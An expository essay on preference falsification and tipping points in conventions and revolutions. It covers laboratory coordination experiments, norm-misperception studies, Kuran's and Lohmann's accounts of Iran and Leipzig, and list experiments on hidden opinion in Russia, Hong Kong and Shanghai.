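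The people who went first tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had always chosen blue, even in societies that switched. The experimenters therefore promised a reward to the four members who had chosen the eventual majority colour for longest. A group of early dissenters formed in all six societies, but only three societies switched. The reward did not encourage people who were slightly less willing to dissent, and without them the early dissenters in the other three societies were stuck, like the second person in Kuran's gapped society. The three successes are weak evidence that the reward helped, because if it had made no difference, all three would still have occurred in the reward version rather than the basic one about one time in 11.

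### Early and slow, or late and sudden

Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, ran a similar experiment with 288 students in groups of 12. The students chose between X and Y for 20 rounds, then played the whole game again. Everyone preferred X at the start. In half of the 24 groups, one more person came to prefer Y each round. In the other half, this had a 75 per cent chance of happening each round. Participants knew these rules and, after every round, saw how many people had chosen each option.

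A participant who chose the option they preferred could earn up to $9, in proportion to the share of the group that made the same choice. The most they could earn from the other option was $3 in the low-pressure groups and $6.43 in the high-pressure groups. If everyone has come to prefer Y but still chooses X, a person who switches alone earns $0.75, which is $2.25 less than before under low pressure and $5.68 less under high pressure.

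All 12 low-pressure groups moved from X to Y in both games. Ten of the 12 high-pressure groups also did, but the other two almost always chose X throughout the 40 rounds, even when every member preferred Y. Participants chose against their own preference about 10 per cent of the time under low pressure and between 24 and 31 per cent under high pressure.

The pressure also affected the pace of the change. In the second game, when one person's preference changed every round, low-pressure groups took six rounds on average before a quarter of the group chose Y, and another four before everyone did. The high-pressure groups that changed took about eight and a half rounds to reach a quarter, but little more than one further round to reach everyone.

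Stronger pressure delayed open dissent and then made it spread faster, as Kuran's theory suggests it would. Early dissent was a poor predictor of when the convention would change, because in several groups one or two people tried Y and then went back to X for several rounds.

### The price of going first

The two experiments used different payments, but one can compare them using two numbers calculated from those payments. Both numbers describe a group in which everyone has come to prefer the new option. The first is how many others must deviate before a person gains by joining them. The second is how many rounds of the new convention it would take to earn back what the first deviant loses in one round.

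| Version | Share of others who must deviate | Rounds to earn back the loss | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, low pressure | 20% | 0.4 | 12 of 12 |
| Blue and green, lower penalty | 23% | 0.9 | 5 of 6 |
| Blue and green, higher gain | 30% | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
| X and Y, high pressure | 40% | 2.2 | 10 of 12 |
| Blue and green, members set the penalty | 40% on average | 4 | 1 of 6 |
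| Blue and green, basic version | 43% | 6 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the versions had a tipping point of 40 per cent. Nearly all the groups switched in one, but hardly any did in the other, where the first dissenters lost nearly twice as much. Whether dissent reaches the tipping point therefore seems to depend partly on how much the first dissenters lose.

Other differences may have contributed. The X and Y groups were smaller, and their members saw everyone's choices after each round. Andreoni and colleagues tested both features with the tipping point held at 43 per cent. Three of six smaller societies switched. Only one of six societies switched when members could instantly see one another's choices, and attempts to start a change were rarer than in the basic version. Seeing how many people still conformed apparently discouraged would-be dissenters.

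### When people do not know which way opinion is moving

Participants in both experiments knew that preferences were shifting towards the new option. In a 2020 experiment on bad social norms, which Duffy and Lafky describe, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy did not tell participants that preferences would shift. Participants chose between two doors. Their earnings depended on a private value for each door and on a social value, which rose with the number of others choosing the same door and fell with the number choosing the other. Most people did much better with one door in the first half, but the other door became more valuable in the second. Groups were more likely to stay with the worse door if members were uncertain about one another's preferences and if the social value was large.

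Duffy and Lafky found no such effect of uncertainty. Groups whose preferences changed at random switched later than the others, but only because their members took longer to come to prefer Y. When groups with the same number of people who preferred Y were compared, uncertainty made no significant difference.

The results are compatible if different kinds of uncertainty have different effects. Someone who knows that each round has a 75 per cent chance of adding another convert can estimate the total number of converts quite well. Someone who doesn't know that opinion is changing at all may take everyone's continued conformity as a sign that others still like the convention. Hidden preferences probably protect a convention most in the second case, which is also closer to what people face under real conventions.

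### A minority that never gives up

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when some people have to keep dissenting after losing money, which nobody in the earlier experiments had to do. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners each gained 10 cents if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents if they didn't.

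Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters' confederates began using a different one and kept using it until the end. Participants couldn't tell who was a confederate, how large the group was or whether they had met a given partner before.

The old name survived in the five groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less. On average, only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of the ordinary participants were using it at the end. In one pair of groups, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that kept the old one.

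Centola and colleagues explain the sharp divide with a model in which people use the name they have met most often in their last 12 rounds. In a simplified version of the calculation, if a quarter of the group are confederates, about 3 per cent of the others will by chance have met the new name more often than the old one. They start using it, so others meet it more often, and the share rises to 5 per cent, then 7, then 8, until everyone uses the new name. If only a fifth of the group are confederates, the share starts at about 1 per cent and levels off below 2 per cent. In the simulations, the tipping point for large groups is about 24 per cent.

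Persistence matters as much as numbers in this model. Confederates who gave up after five rounds would have converted nobody, however many there were, because no one could yet have encountered the new name in half of their last 12 rounds.

Centola and colleagues emphasise that the figure of a quarter is specific to this setting. In their simulations, the tipping point rises to 40 per cent if people remember their last 100 rounds. It falls below 10 per cent if people like the new name twice as much as the old. If they liked the old name twice as much, the simplified calculation would put it at a little over 40 per cent.

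The convention in the experiment also was not backed by social sanctions. Participants lost money when they failed to coordinate, but nobody disapproved of the new name or punished those who used it, and nobody had reason to be attached to the old one. Ordinary participants had no reason to start the change because they had nothing to gain from the new name. The confederates started it because that was their job. The experiment shows what a committed minority can achieve, but not how a minority of that size would form or stay committed if its members faced real penalties.

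### Whether disclosing private opinion is enough

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether disclosing people's preferences helps to overturn a convention. They kept the tipping point at 43 per cent, the level at which no society had switched, but held a poll in round 14, when a clear majority could be expected to prefer green. Five of six societies then abandoned blue. In another version, the instructions described how preferences had developed in other societies, and four of six abandoned blue.

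Participants in the basic version could already work out roughly how many people preferred green, so the poll probably helped more by giving them a shared moment at which to expect others to move than by informing them. The estimates support this. The poll led people to expect that their own deviation would speed up the switch by 345 per cent more rounds. If they started from the estimated average of 1.7 rounds, they would then expect nearly eight, more than the six needed to make going first worthwhile.

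Outside the laboratory, people often misjudge what others think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) examines this among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically have the final word on whether their wives work. Fewer than 15 per cent of women and girls over 15 there were in the labour market in 2017, according to *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, the poverty-research organisation J-PAL's summary of the experiment with 500 men in Riyadh. The vast majority of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed, even among their own neighbours.

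The researchers corrected the beliefs of a randomly chosen group of the men, who became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, although signing up was costly. Four months later, their wives were more likely than other men's wives to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home. In a separate recruitment experiment with a local company, Bursztyn and colleagues told randomly chosen women the actual level of support, which led some to switch to work outside the home.

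Information about other people's opinions changed behaviour without any change in the law or in the men's own views. But applications and interviews are early steps, and a few hundred couples can take them without overturning a convention. The experiment also doesn't show whether neighbours became less disapproving.

Some of the husbands may have feared disapproval that few of their peers would have expressed, and accurate information could remove that fear even if nobody else changed. In the blue and green experiment, the penalty for going first was real, and learning from the poll what others preferred did not reduce it. Correcting beliefs should therefore work better where people exaggerate the penalties than where false enforcement makes them real.

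In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá. Almost everyone supported working mothers, but both men and women substantially underestimated this support, especially men's. This repeats the Saudi finding about beliefs, though not the finding that correcting them changes behaviour. Mistaken beliefs may also be only one of several obstacles. Allen, Gilligan and colleagues (2026), who study norms about work in Egypt, point out that a lack of childcare and secure transport also keeps women in low-income settings out of work, and that norms about gender roles help these barriers persist.

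Removing a practical barrier can have a large effect on its own. After Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on women driving, Daher, Field and colleagues randomly allocated scarce places in driver training (*Drivers of Change*, 2025). Women who received a place were 41 per cent more likely to be employed, but 19 per cent less likely to be able to make purchases without their family's permission. The two effects appeared in different groups of women. Some families seem to have responded to a woman's new freedom of movement by tightening control over her spending, so a gain in one area need not mean the underlying norm has weakened.

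In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) used language models to simulate hidden dissent. In each of 100 scenarios, YS assigned 16 of 20 agents a private view against a group policy and later inserted a message openly criticising it. Across eight models, between 64 and 94 per cent of the agents assigned to oppose the policy made neutral or supportive statements in public. After the critical message, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in 26 per cent or fewer with each of the other models. A hint that several others shared the criticism raised GPT-4o's figure to 64 per cent, while a claim that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent opposition lowered it to 25 per cent. YS concludes that such simulations may overestimate the stability of social norms. That may be right, but the rarity of such large rises does not prove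 it, since human groups also often keep a convention after one person dissents.

### Comparing the size of the shocks

In the basic blue and green experiment, the convention survived the largest possible change in private preferences, from everyone preferring blue to everyone preferring green. This strongly supports the sanctions view's claim that news about merit alone does little to change a convention with high penalties.

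Changing the gains and penalties overturned the same convention, but the experimenters tested large changes, and even the smallest change that the model predicts would work cuts penalties by about half. Visible dissent also had to be substantial. In the naming experiment, a fifth of the group dissented persistently and failed to overturn the old name, even though the only penalty for abandoning it was the loss from a mismatch.

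The poll is harder to classify as a small or large shock. It was small in that it left everyone's preferences, gains and penalties unchanged, yet it overturned a convention that had survived a complete reversal of private opinion. It changed expectations a great deal, and participants had already come to prefer the alternative. The experimenters arranged the poll, so no participant had to risk proposing one.

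## What revolutions and hidden-opinion surveys show

The experimenters in the blue and green experiment knew what every participant preferred, but nobody knew the private preferences of all the citizens of Iran in 1977 or East Germany in the summer of 1989. Both governments looked secure shortly before they fell. Kuran's theory explains such surprises, but so do other theories, including the herd view. To tell which theory fits a real collapse better, researchers need details such as what people privately thought beforehand and why they joined the opposition.

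### Surprise in Iran and Eastern Europe

In a study from September 1977, 16 months before Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi left Iran for exile, the CIA judged his position very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but the CIA considered them minor disturbances that the police could handle. According to Kuran's 1989 article, the Soviet Union backed the Shah until his last few weeks in power, and China, Britain, Turkey and Pakistan backed him almost to the end.

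People inside Iranian politics didn't foresee the revolution either. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe, and the leaders of Tudeh, the pro-Soviet communist party, agreed. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, publicly predicted the monarchy was about to collapse, but that spring he told close associates the Shah would survive. In December his aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his permission to stay in France ran out in April.

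The revolution could have been a surprise simply because most Iranians supported the Shah until near the end of his rule. Kuran's evidence that Iranians hid their dissent comes mainly from the elite. When the Shah founded the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join, though many privately resented having to. Some senior officials criticised the lavish celebrations of 2,500 years of Persian monarchy, but only to family and close friends. Much of this evidence comes from accounts that people gave after the revolution, when they had good reason to claim they had never liked the Shah. Kuran himself expects people to claim they lost faith in a fallen government earlier than they did.

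Kuran attributes the start of the collapse largely to lighter repression. The Shah wanted to pre-empt pressure from US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign, so he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military tribunals. He then wavered over using force against the growing crowds. A collapse that follows popular concessions is hard to explain with theories that trace revolutions to rising anger, but it fits both Kuran's theory and the sanctions view. It fits the herd view less well, because a herd doesn't depend on penalties. But a freer press also spreads news, so Iranians may have learned something about their government as well as losing their fear of it.

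In early 1990, at Kuran's request, a West German polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Kuran's 1991 article reports that 76 per cent said it had completely surprised them, 18 per cent had expected it but not so soon, and only 5 per cent had expected it. People tend to exaggerate afterwards how much they foresaw, so the true share who were surprised was probably higher.

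### Two readings of the Leipzig demonstrations

In June 1953, 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt against their government, which suppressed it violently. Mass demonstrations were unheard of after that until 1989. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* explains that the 1989 protests in Leipzig grew out of prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church, because at first people could express their anger only in the relative safety of churches. Around 1,200 people gathered at the church on 4 September, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*.

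The weekly marches began on 25 September with several thousand people. On 9 October about 70,000 marched, and the security forces let them pass. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*), three days before the Berlin Wall fell. The marches continued every Monday until 18 December.

On Kuran's reading, most of these people had opposed the government for years, and each march made it safer for those with slightly higher thresholds to join the next. One marcher's memory, quoted in Dale's *Who were ‘the people’?*, fits this reading well. The marcher walked into the crowd alone, calling out "We are the people!", quietly at first and then louder and louder, and recalled, "I saw police but felt no fear."

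The political scientist Susanne Lohmann proposed a different reading in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), which covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. In Lohmann's account, people know how the regime has treated them but not whether their experience is typical. People give something up to march, so others can learn something from the turnout about how many have had bad experiences. Lohmann argues that the regime could no longer survive once the marches had revealed how bad it was.

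Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of people have had a bad experience if the regime is tolerable, and 70 per cent if it is rotten. Of a city's 100 residents, ten are committed opponents who always march, and 50 are moderates who march only if they have had a bad experience. The other 40 stay at home and watch. They should expect about 25 marchers if the regime is tolerable and 45 if it is rotten, so a turnout of 45 would persuade them that it is rotten. If the city instead had 40 committed opponents and 20 moderates, they should expect about 46 marchers under a tolerable regime and 54 under a rotten one, so a turnout of 45 would suggest that the regime is tolerable.

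In Lohmann's theory, the effect of a march therefore depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations and on whether moderates take part. People discount extremists, who would have come anyway. Lohmann calls this an informational cascade, but unlike farmers who follow the village herd and reveal nothing about their own trials, moderates who march reveal that they have had a bad experience.

| Question | Kuran's reading | Lohmann's reading |
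|---|---|---|
| What did most people privately think before the marches? | They already opposed the government | Many were unsure how bad it was |
| Why did a large march attract more people? | It made joining safer and more rewarding | It showed that others had also had bad experiences |
| Whose participation mattered most? | Anyone's, if it brought the crowd to other people's thresholds | That of moderates |
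| What happens after the regime gives way? | Opposition to it stays open, whether or not people march | Marches fade because people learn less from them |

The marches faded, as Lohmann's reading predicts. This is only weak evidence against Kuran, because people who no longer need to hide their opposition may also see no further need to march. Some of the 42 demonstrations took place in 1991, after East Germany had ceased to exist and when few people had reason to fear criticising its former rulers. Kuran's theory barely applies to those demonstrations, whereas Lohmann applies one model to all five cycles.

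The events of 9 October fit both Kuran's and Lohmann's readings. The security forces' restraint showed that marching was less dangerous than people had feared, and the size of the crowd showed that discontent reached far beyond known dissidents. A secret ballot in August 1989 might have shown which reading was right, because a large majority against the government would have supported Kuran's, while a divided or undecided public would have supported Lohmann's.

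Surveys taken after a revolution are poor evidence of what people believed during it. In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents about the protests of autumn 1989. Many said they had believed their own participation could make a difference, and the researchers concluded that people had protested partly because they overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded and would probably have answered differently if they had failed. Opp replied that the surveys were still better evidence of the protesters' attitudes than Lohmann's formal model, which he said had unrealistic assumptions and no data behind it. Opp is right that a model can't establish what people in Leipzig believed, but answers given a year after the protests succeeded aren't a safe guide either.

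### Whether a theory that predicts surprise can be tested

Kuran's theory seems hard to refute. If a calm country erupts, it must have had a lot of hidden dissent, and if it stays calm, it may have had too little or its tipping point may have been too high. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, answered that his theory predicts that revolutions will be unpredictable. Someone who repeatedly forecast them correctly would prove the theory wrong.

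In the same journal issue, the sociologist Randall Collins defended a forecast of Soviet decline that he had derived from geopolitics years before the collapse. That forecast does little to weaken Kuran's claim, because it described a trend over decades and did not identify when citizens would turn on their governments. The sociologist François Chazel also sees some merit in the arguments for unpredictability, since it is so uncertain whether discontented people will mobilise. Chazel credits the historian Nikki Keddie's work on Iran with promoting the idea behind Kuran's theory, that drastic consequences need not have equally large causes.

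But failed forecasts aren't evidence for Kuran's theory over its rivals, because forecasters would also fail if citizens had formed a fragile herd or if the outcome depended on who happened to join the first crowd. In Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (2011), written during the Arab uprisings, Kuran argued that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from speaking openly. Because this claim includes no estimate of how often such uprisings should occur, decades of calm under a repressive government would not contradict it.

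Other implications of the theory are easier to check. If discontent alone can't start a revolution, unrest should not simply rise and fall with it. Kuran cites a study by Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. This finding supports Kuran's theory over those based on discontent alone, but it doesn't show that French people were hiding their views.

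Computer simulations can show how often Kuran's mechanism should produce a collapse. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, the political scientists Ian Lustick and Dan Miodownik added details to Kuran's theory because it left too much unspecified to simulate. Their model produced cascades that were rare but sweeping, as real revolutions seem to be.

In Lustick and Miodownik's simulations, the chance of a cascade depended heavily on how much people knew about the behaviour of the whole population. Differences in how far "early followers" could see mattered considerably more than the influence of those who dissented first. The outcome in the ten-person societies likewise depended on the third person, but in the simulations such a person also had to notice the first two dissenters.

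In *An Agent-Based Model of Centralized Institutions, Social Network Technology, and Revolution*, Makowsky and Rubin (2011) simulated 1,600 citizens on a grid. Each citizen balanced their own view against the behaviour of their contacts and the demands of two authorities, such as a ruler and an army. A government was more centralised if the second authority had stronger reasons to follow the first. Partway through each run, a shock made some citizens care more about expressing their own view.

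Centralisation led citizens to hide their views more. It also made the system harder to change when citizens could choose contacts only from nearby. But when they could choose contacts from further away, more centralised governments changed more after a shock. Makowsky and Rubin suggest that this is why such governments often restrict the media and the internet.

The shocks that hit 30 per cent of citizens or fewer were too small to start a cascade, and the reach of people's contacts mattered most when a shock hit 40 to 60 per cent. These results depend on the assumptions, and in the ten-person example a single change of mind was enough to start one. Still, they suggest that hidden dissent can make a collapse abrupt without making it easy to start.

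### When a larger protest keeps people at home

Kuran's model assumes that people are more willing to dissent if they expect more other people to do so. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this assumption before Hong Kong's pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week beforehand, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to march and what share of the other participants they thought planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students the true share, 17 per cent. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone.

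The information raised expected turnout among students who had guessed too low, and their own participation fell. Among students who had guessed too high, expected turnout fell and participation rose.

| Original guess | Effect on the turnout students expected | Marched without the information | Marched with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 percentage points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
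| Above 17% | Down 9.5 percentage points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and the drop in the first group would be weak evidence by itself. The increase in the second group is harder to attribute to chance. It also seems unlikely that students gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because hearing that a march was popular should then have made them more likely to say they had gone.

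Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why expecting a larger crowd might deter people from marching. A certain number of marchers may be enough to send the message, so others can stay home. Students also thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger protest. Finally, joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment, much as Bénabou and Tirole's "admirable" acts bring more honour when few people do them.

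A small model in Lohmann's 1997 essay illustrates how the same person can respond to both kinds of incentive. Ten people would each gain 1 unit if their government fell, which requires at least three of them to revolt. Each has a private cost of revolting, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and revolts if their chance of making the difference is greater than that cost. A person makes the difference only if exactly two of the other nine revolt. If each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of revolting, the chance that exactly two do is 17 per cent. It rises to 31 per cent when each has a 22 per cent chance of revolting, but falls to 7 per cent when each has a 50 per cent chance.

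Expecting more protest therefore encourages people up to a point and then discourages them. The model has one stable equilibrium in which nobody revolts and another in which each person revolts with 28 per cent probability. The tipping point between them is just under 4 per cent. A group that passes it still doesn't reach the near-unanimous dissent of Kuran's societies, and its revolt succeeds only about 57 per cent of the time.

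Unlike East Germany in 1989, Hong Kong in 2016 had a government that tolerated peaceful marches, which took place every year. Where all protest is illegal and a crackdown is almost certain, a bigger crowd mainly reduces each person's risk. Cantoni and colleagues therefore expect larger turnout to encourage people to join one-off uprisings and protests in places like Eastern Europe before 1989. Their result limits Kuran's assumption but does not overturn his account of Leipzig. Where a government allows some dissent, however, a surge in visible opposition may lead sympathisers to stay at home, which would make a cascade less likely.

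### List experiments in Russia

One way to find hidden dissent before a collapse is the list experiment, which asks about opinions that people are afraid to admit. In January 2015, researchers showed one random group of Russians a list of three politicians and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Another group saw the same list with President Vladimir Putin added.

The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second supported 1.92. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they did. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) concluded from this and similar experiments that his support was mostly sincere.

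The method doesn't protect everyone, because a person who says "none" has revealed that they don't support Putin. But it can uncover opinions that people hide. When Cantoni and colleagues asked Hong Kong students directly, 22 per cent supported using violence to gain political rights, but a list experiment put the figure at about 39 per cent. The two methods showed no significant difference in the share who supported independence or disliked the Chinese Communist Party, so these students seem to have hidden only their most dangerous opinion.

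Later results from Russia at first appear to show much more concealment. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found that list experiments in 2020 and 2021 put Putin's support 9 to 23 percentage points lower than answers to direct questions did, and often under 50 per cent. But they also ran the experiment with figures Russians had no obvious reason to fear criticising, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

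| Survey | Figure | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44%, from two lists | 23 and 19 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

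Russians were unlikely to have been as afraid to criticise Castro or the Soviet leader Brezhnev, who died in 1982, as they were to criticise Putin. The gaps more probably arose because people tend to undercount when a list gets longer, a bias known as artificial deflation. In June 2022 the researchers also tried lists of statements about everyday matters instead of politicians, and the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Frye and colleagues think it most plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification.

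They found almost no gap for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom 20 to 22 per cent of people openly supported in early 2021. If lists undercount support for everyone, some people were hiding their support for Navalny. But the bias may vary with a politician's popularity, so we can't simply subtract Castro's gap from Putin's or add it to Navalny's figure.

Changes over time are easier to interpret if the bias stayed the same. Putin's support rose by 15 points between June 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and June 2022, after it, both in direct answers and on the list of historical leaders. The increase therefore seems to have been mostly real. IStories (2024) reported that direct polling by the Levada Center still put approval at 85 to 87 per cent in 2024.

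Sincere support may also depend on what people think others believe. In survey experiments by Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (*Endogenous Popularity*), Russians who received information that cast doubt on Putin's popularity became less supportive of him. List experiments suggested that their opinions had really changed. This is closer to Lohmann's account than to Kuran's, because these people seem to have learned from others' opinions instead of revealing a view they already held. A leader's support could therefore collapse quickly, even shortly after a secret ballot showed that a majority sincerely supported the leader.

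A government could not have learned from any of these surveys how close it was to a tipping point. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the January 2015 estimate ran from 70 to 91 per cent, while the tipping point in Kuran's discontented country fell to 2 per cent before the end. A list experiment, like a secret ballot, also doesn't reveal people's thresholds.

### A purge in Shanghai

Jiang and Yang's *Lying or Believing?* (2016) studies preference falsification in China, where surveys can rarely ask about sensitive topics. It uses a national social survey that happened to be under way on 25 September 2006, when national television announced that the authorities had dismissed Shanghai's Communist Party chief, Chen Liangyu, for corruption. Chen was popular locally, and foreign media described his dismissal as part of a power struggle. Interviewers had spoken to 119 people in Shanghai before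 the announcement and spoke to another 281 after it.

Jiang and Yang compared how answers to two kinds of question changed after the announcement. Some asked openly about support for the state, while others, such as how happy people were and what they thought of the legal system, were less sensitive but likely to reflect their reaction to the purge. After the purge, people in Shanghai expressed much more support for the state. But they were less happy and more cynical about the law, and their views on official corruption barely changed, as if they did not believe the official story.

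The gap was widest among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users, public employees and people who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution. These were mostly the kinds of people Jiang and Yang had expected to falsify most, those who had access to other sources of information and were vulnerable to political punishment. The support public employees express may therefore be an especially poor guide to their loyalty, even though a government depends on them to carry out its orders.

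The finding holds only if the indirect questions measure political support. Someone could be saddened by a local leader's fall, or lose faith in the courts, and still sincerely support the national government. The method also measures only a change over a few weeks, not how much falsification there was before the purge. But if Jiang and Yang are right, falsification varies with perceived danger, and a government can appear to gain support while losing it.
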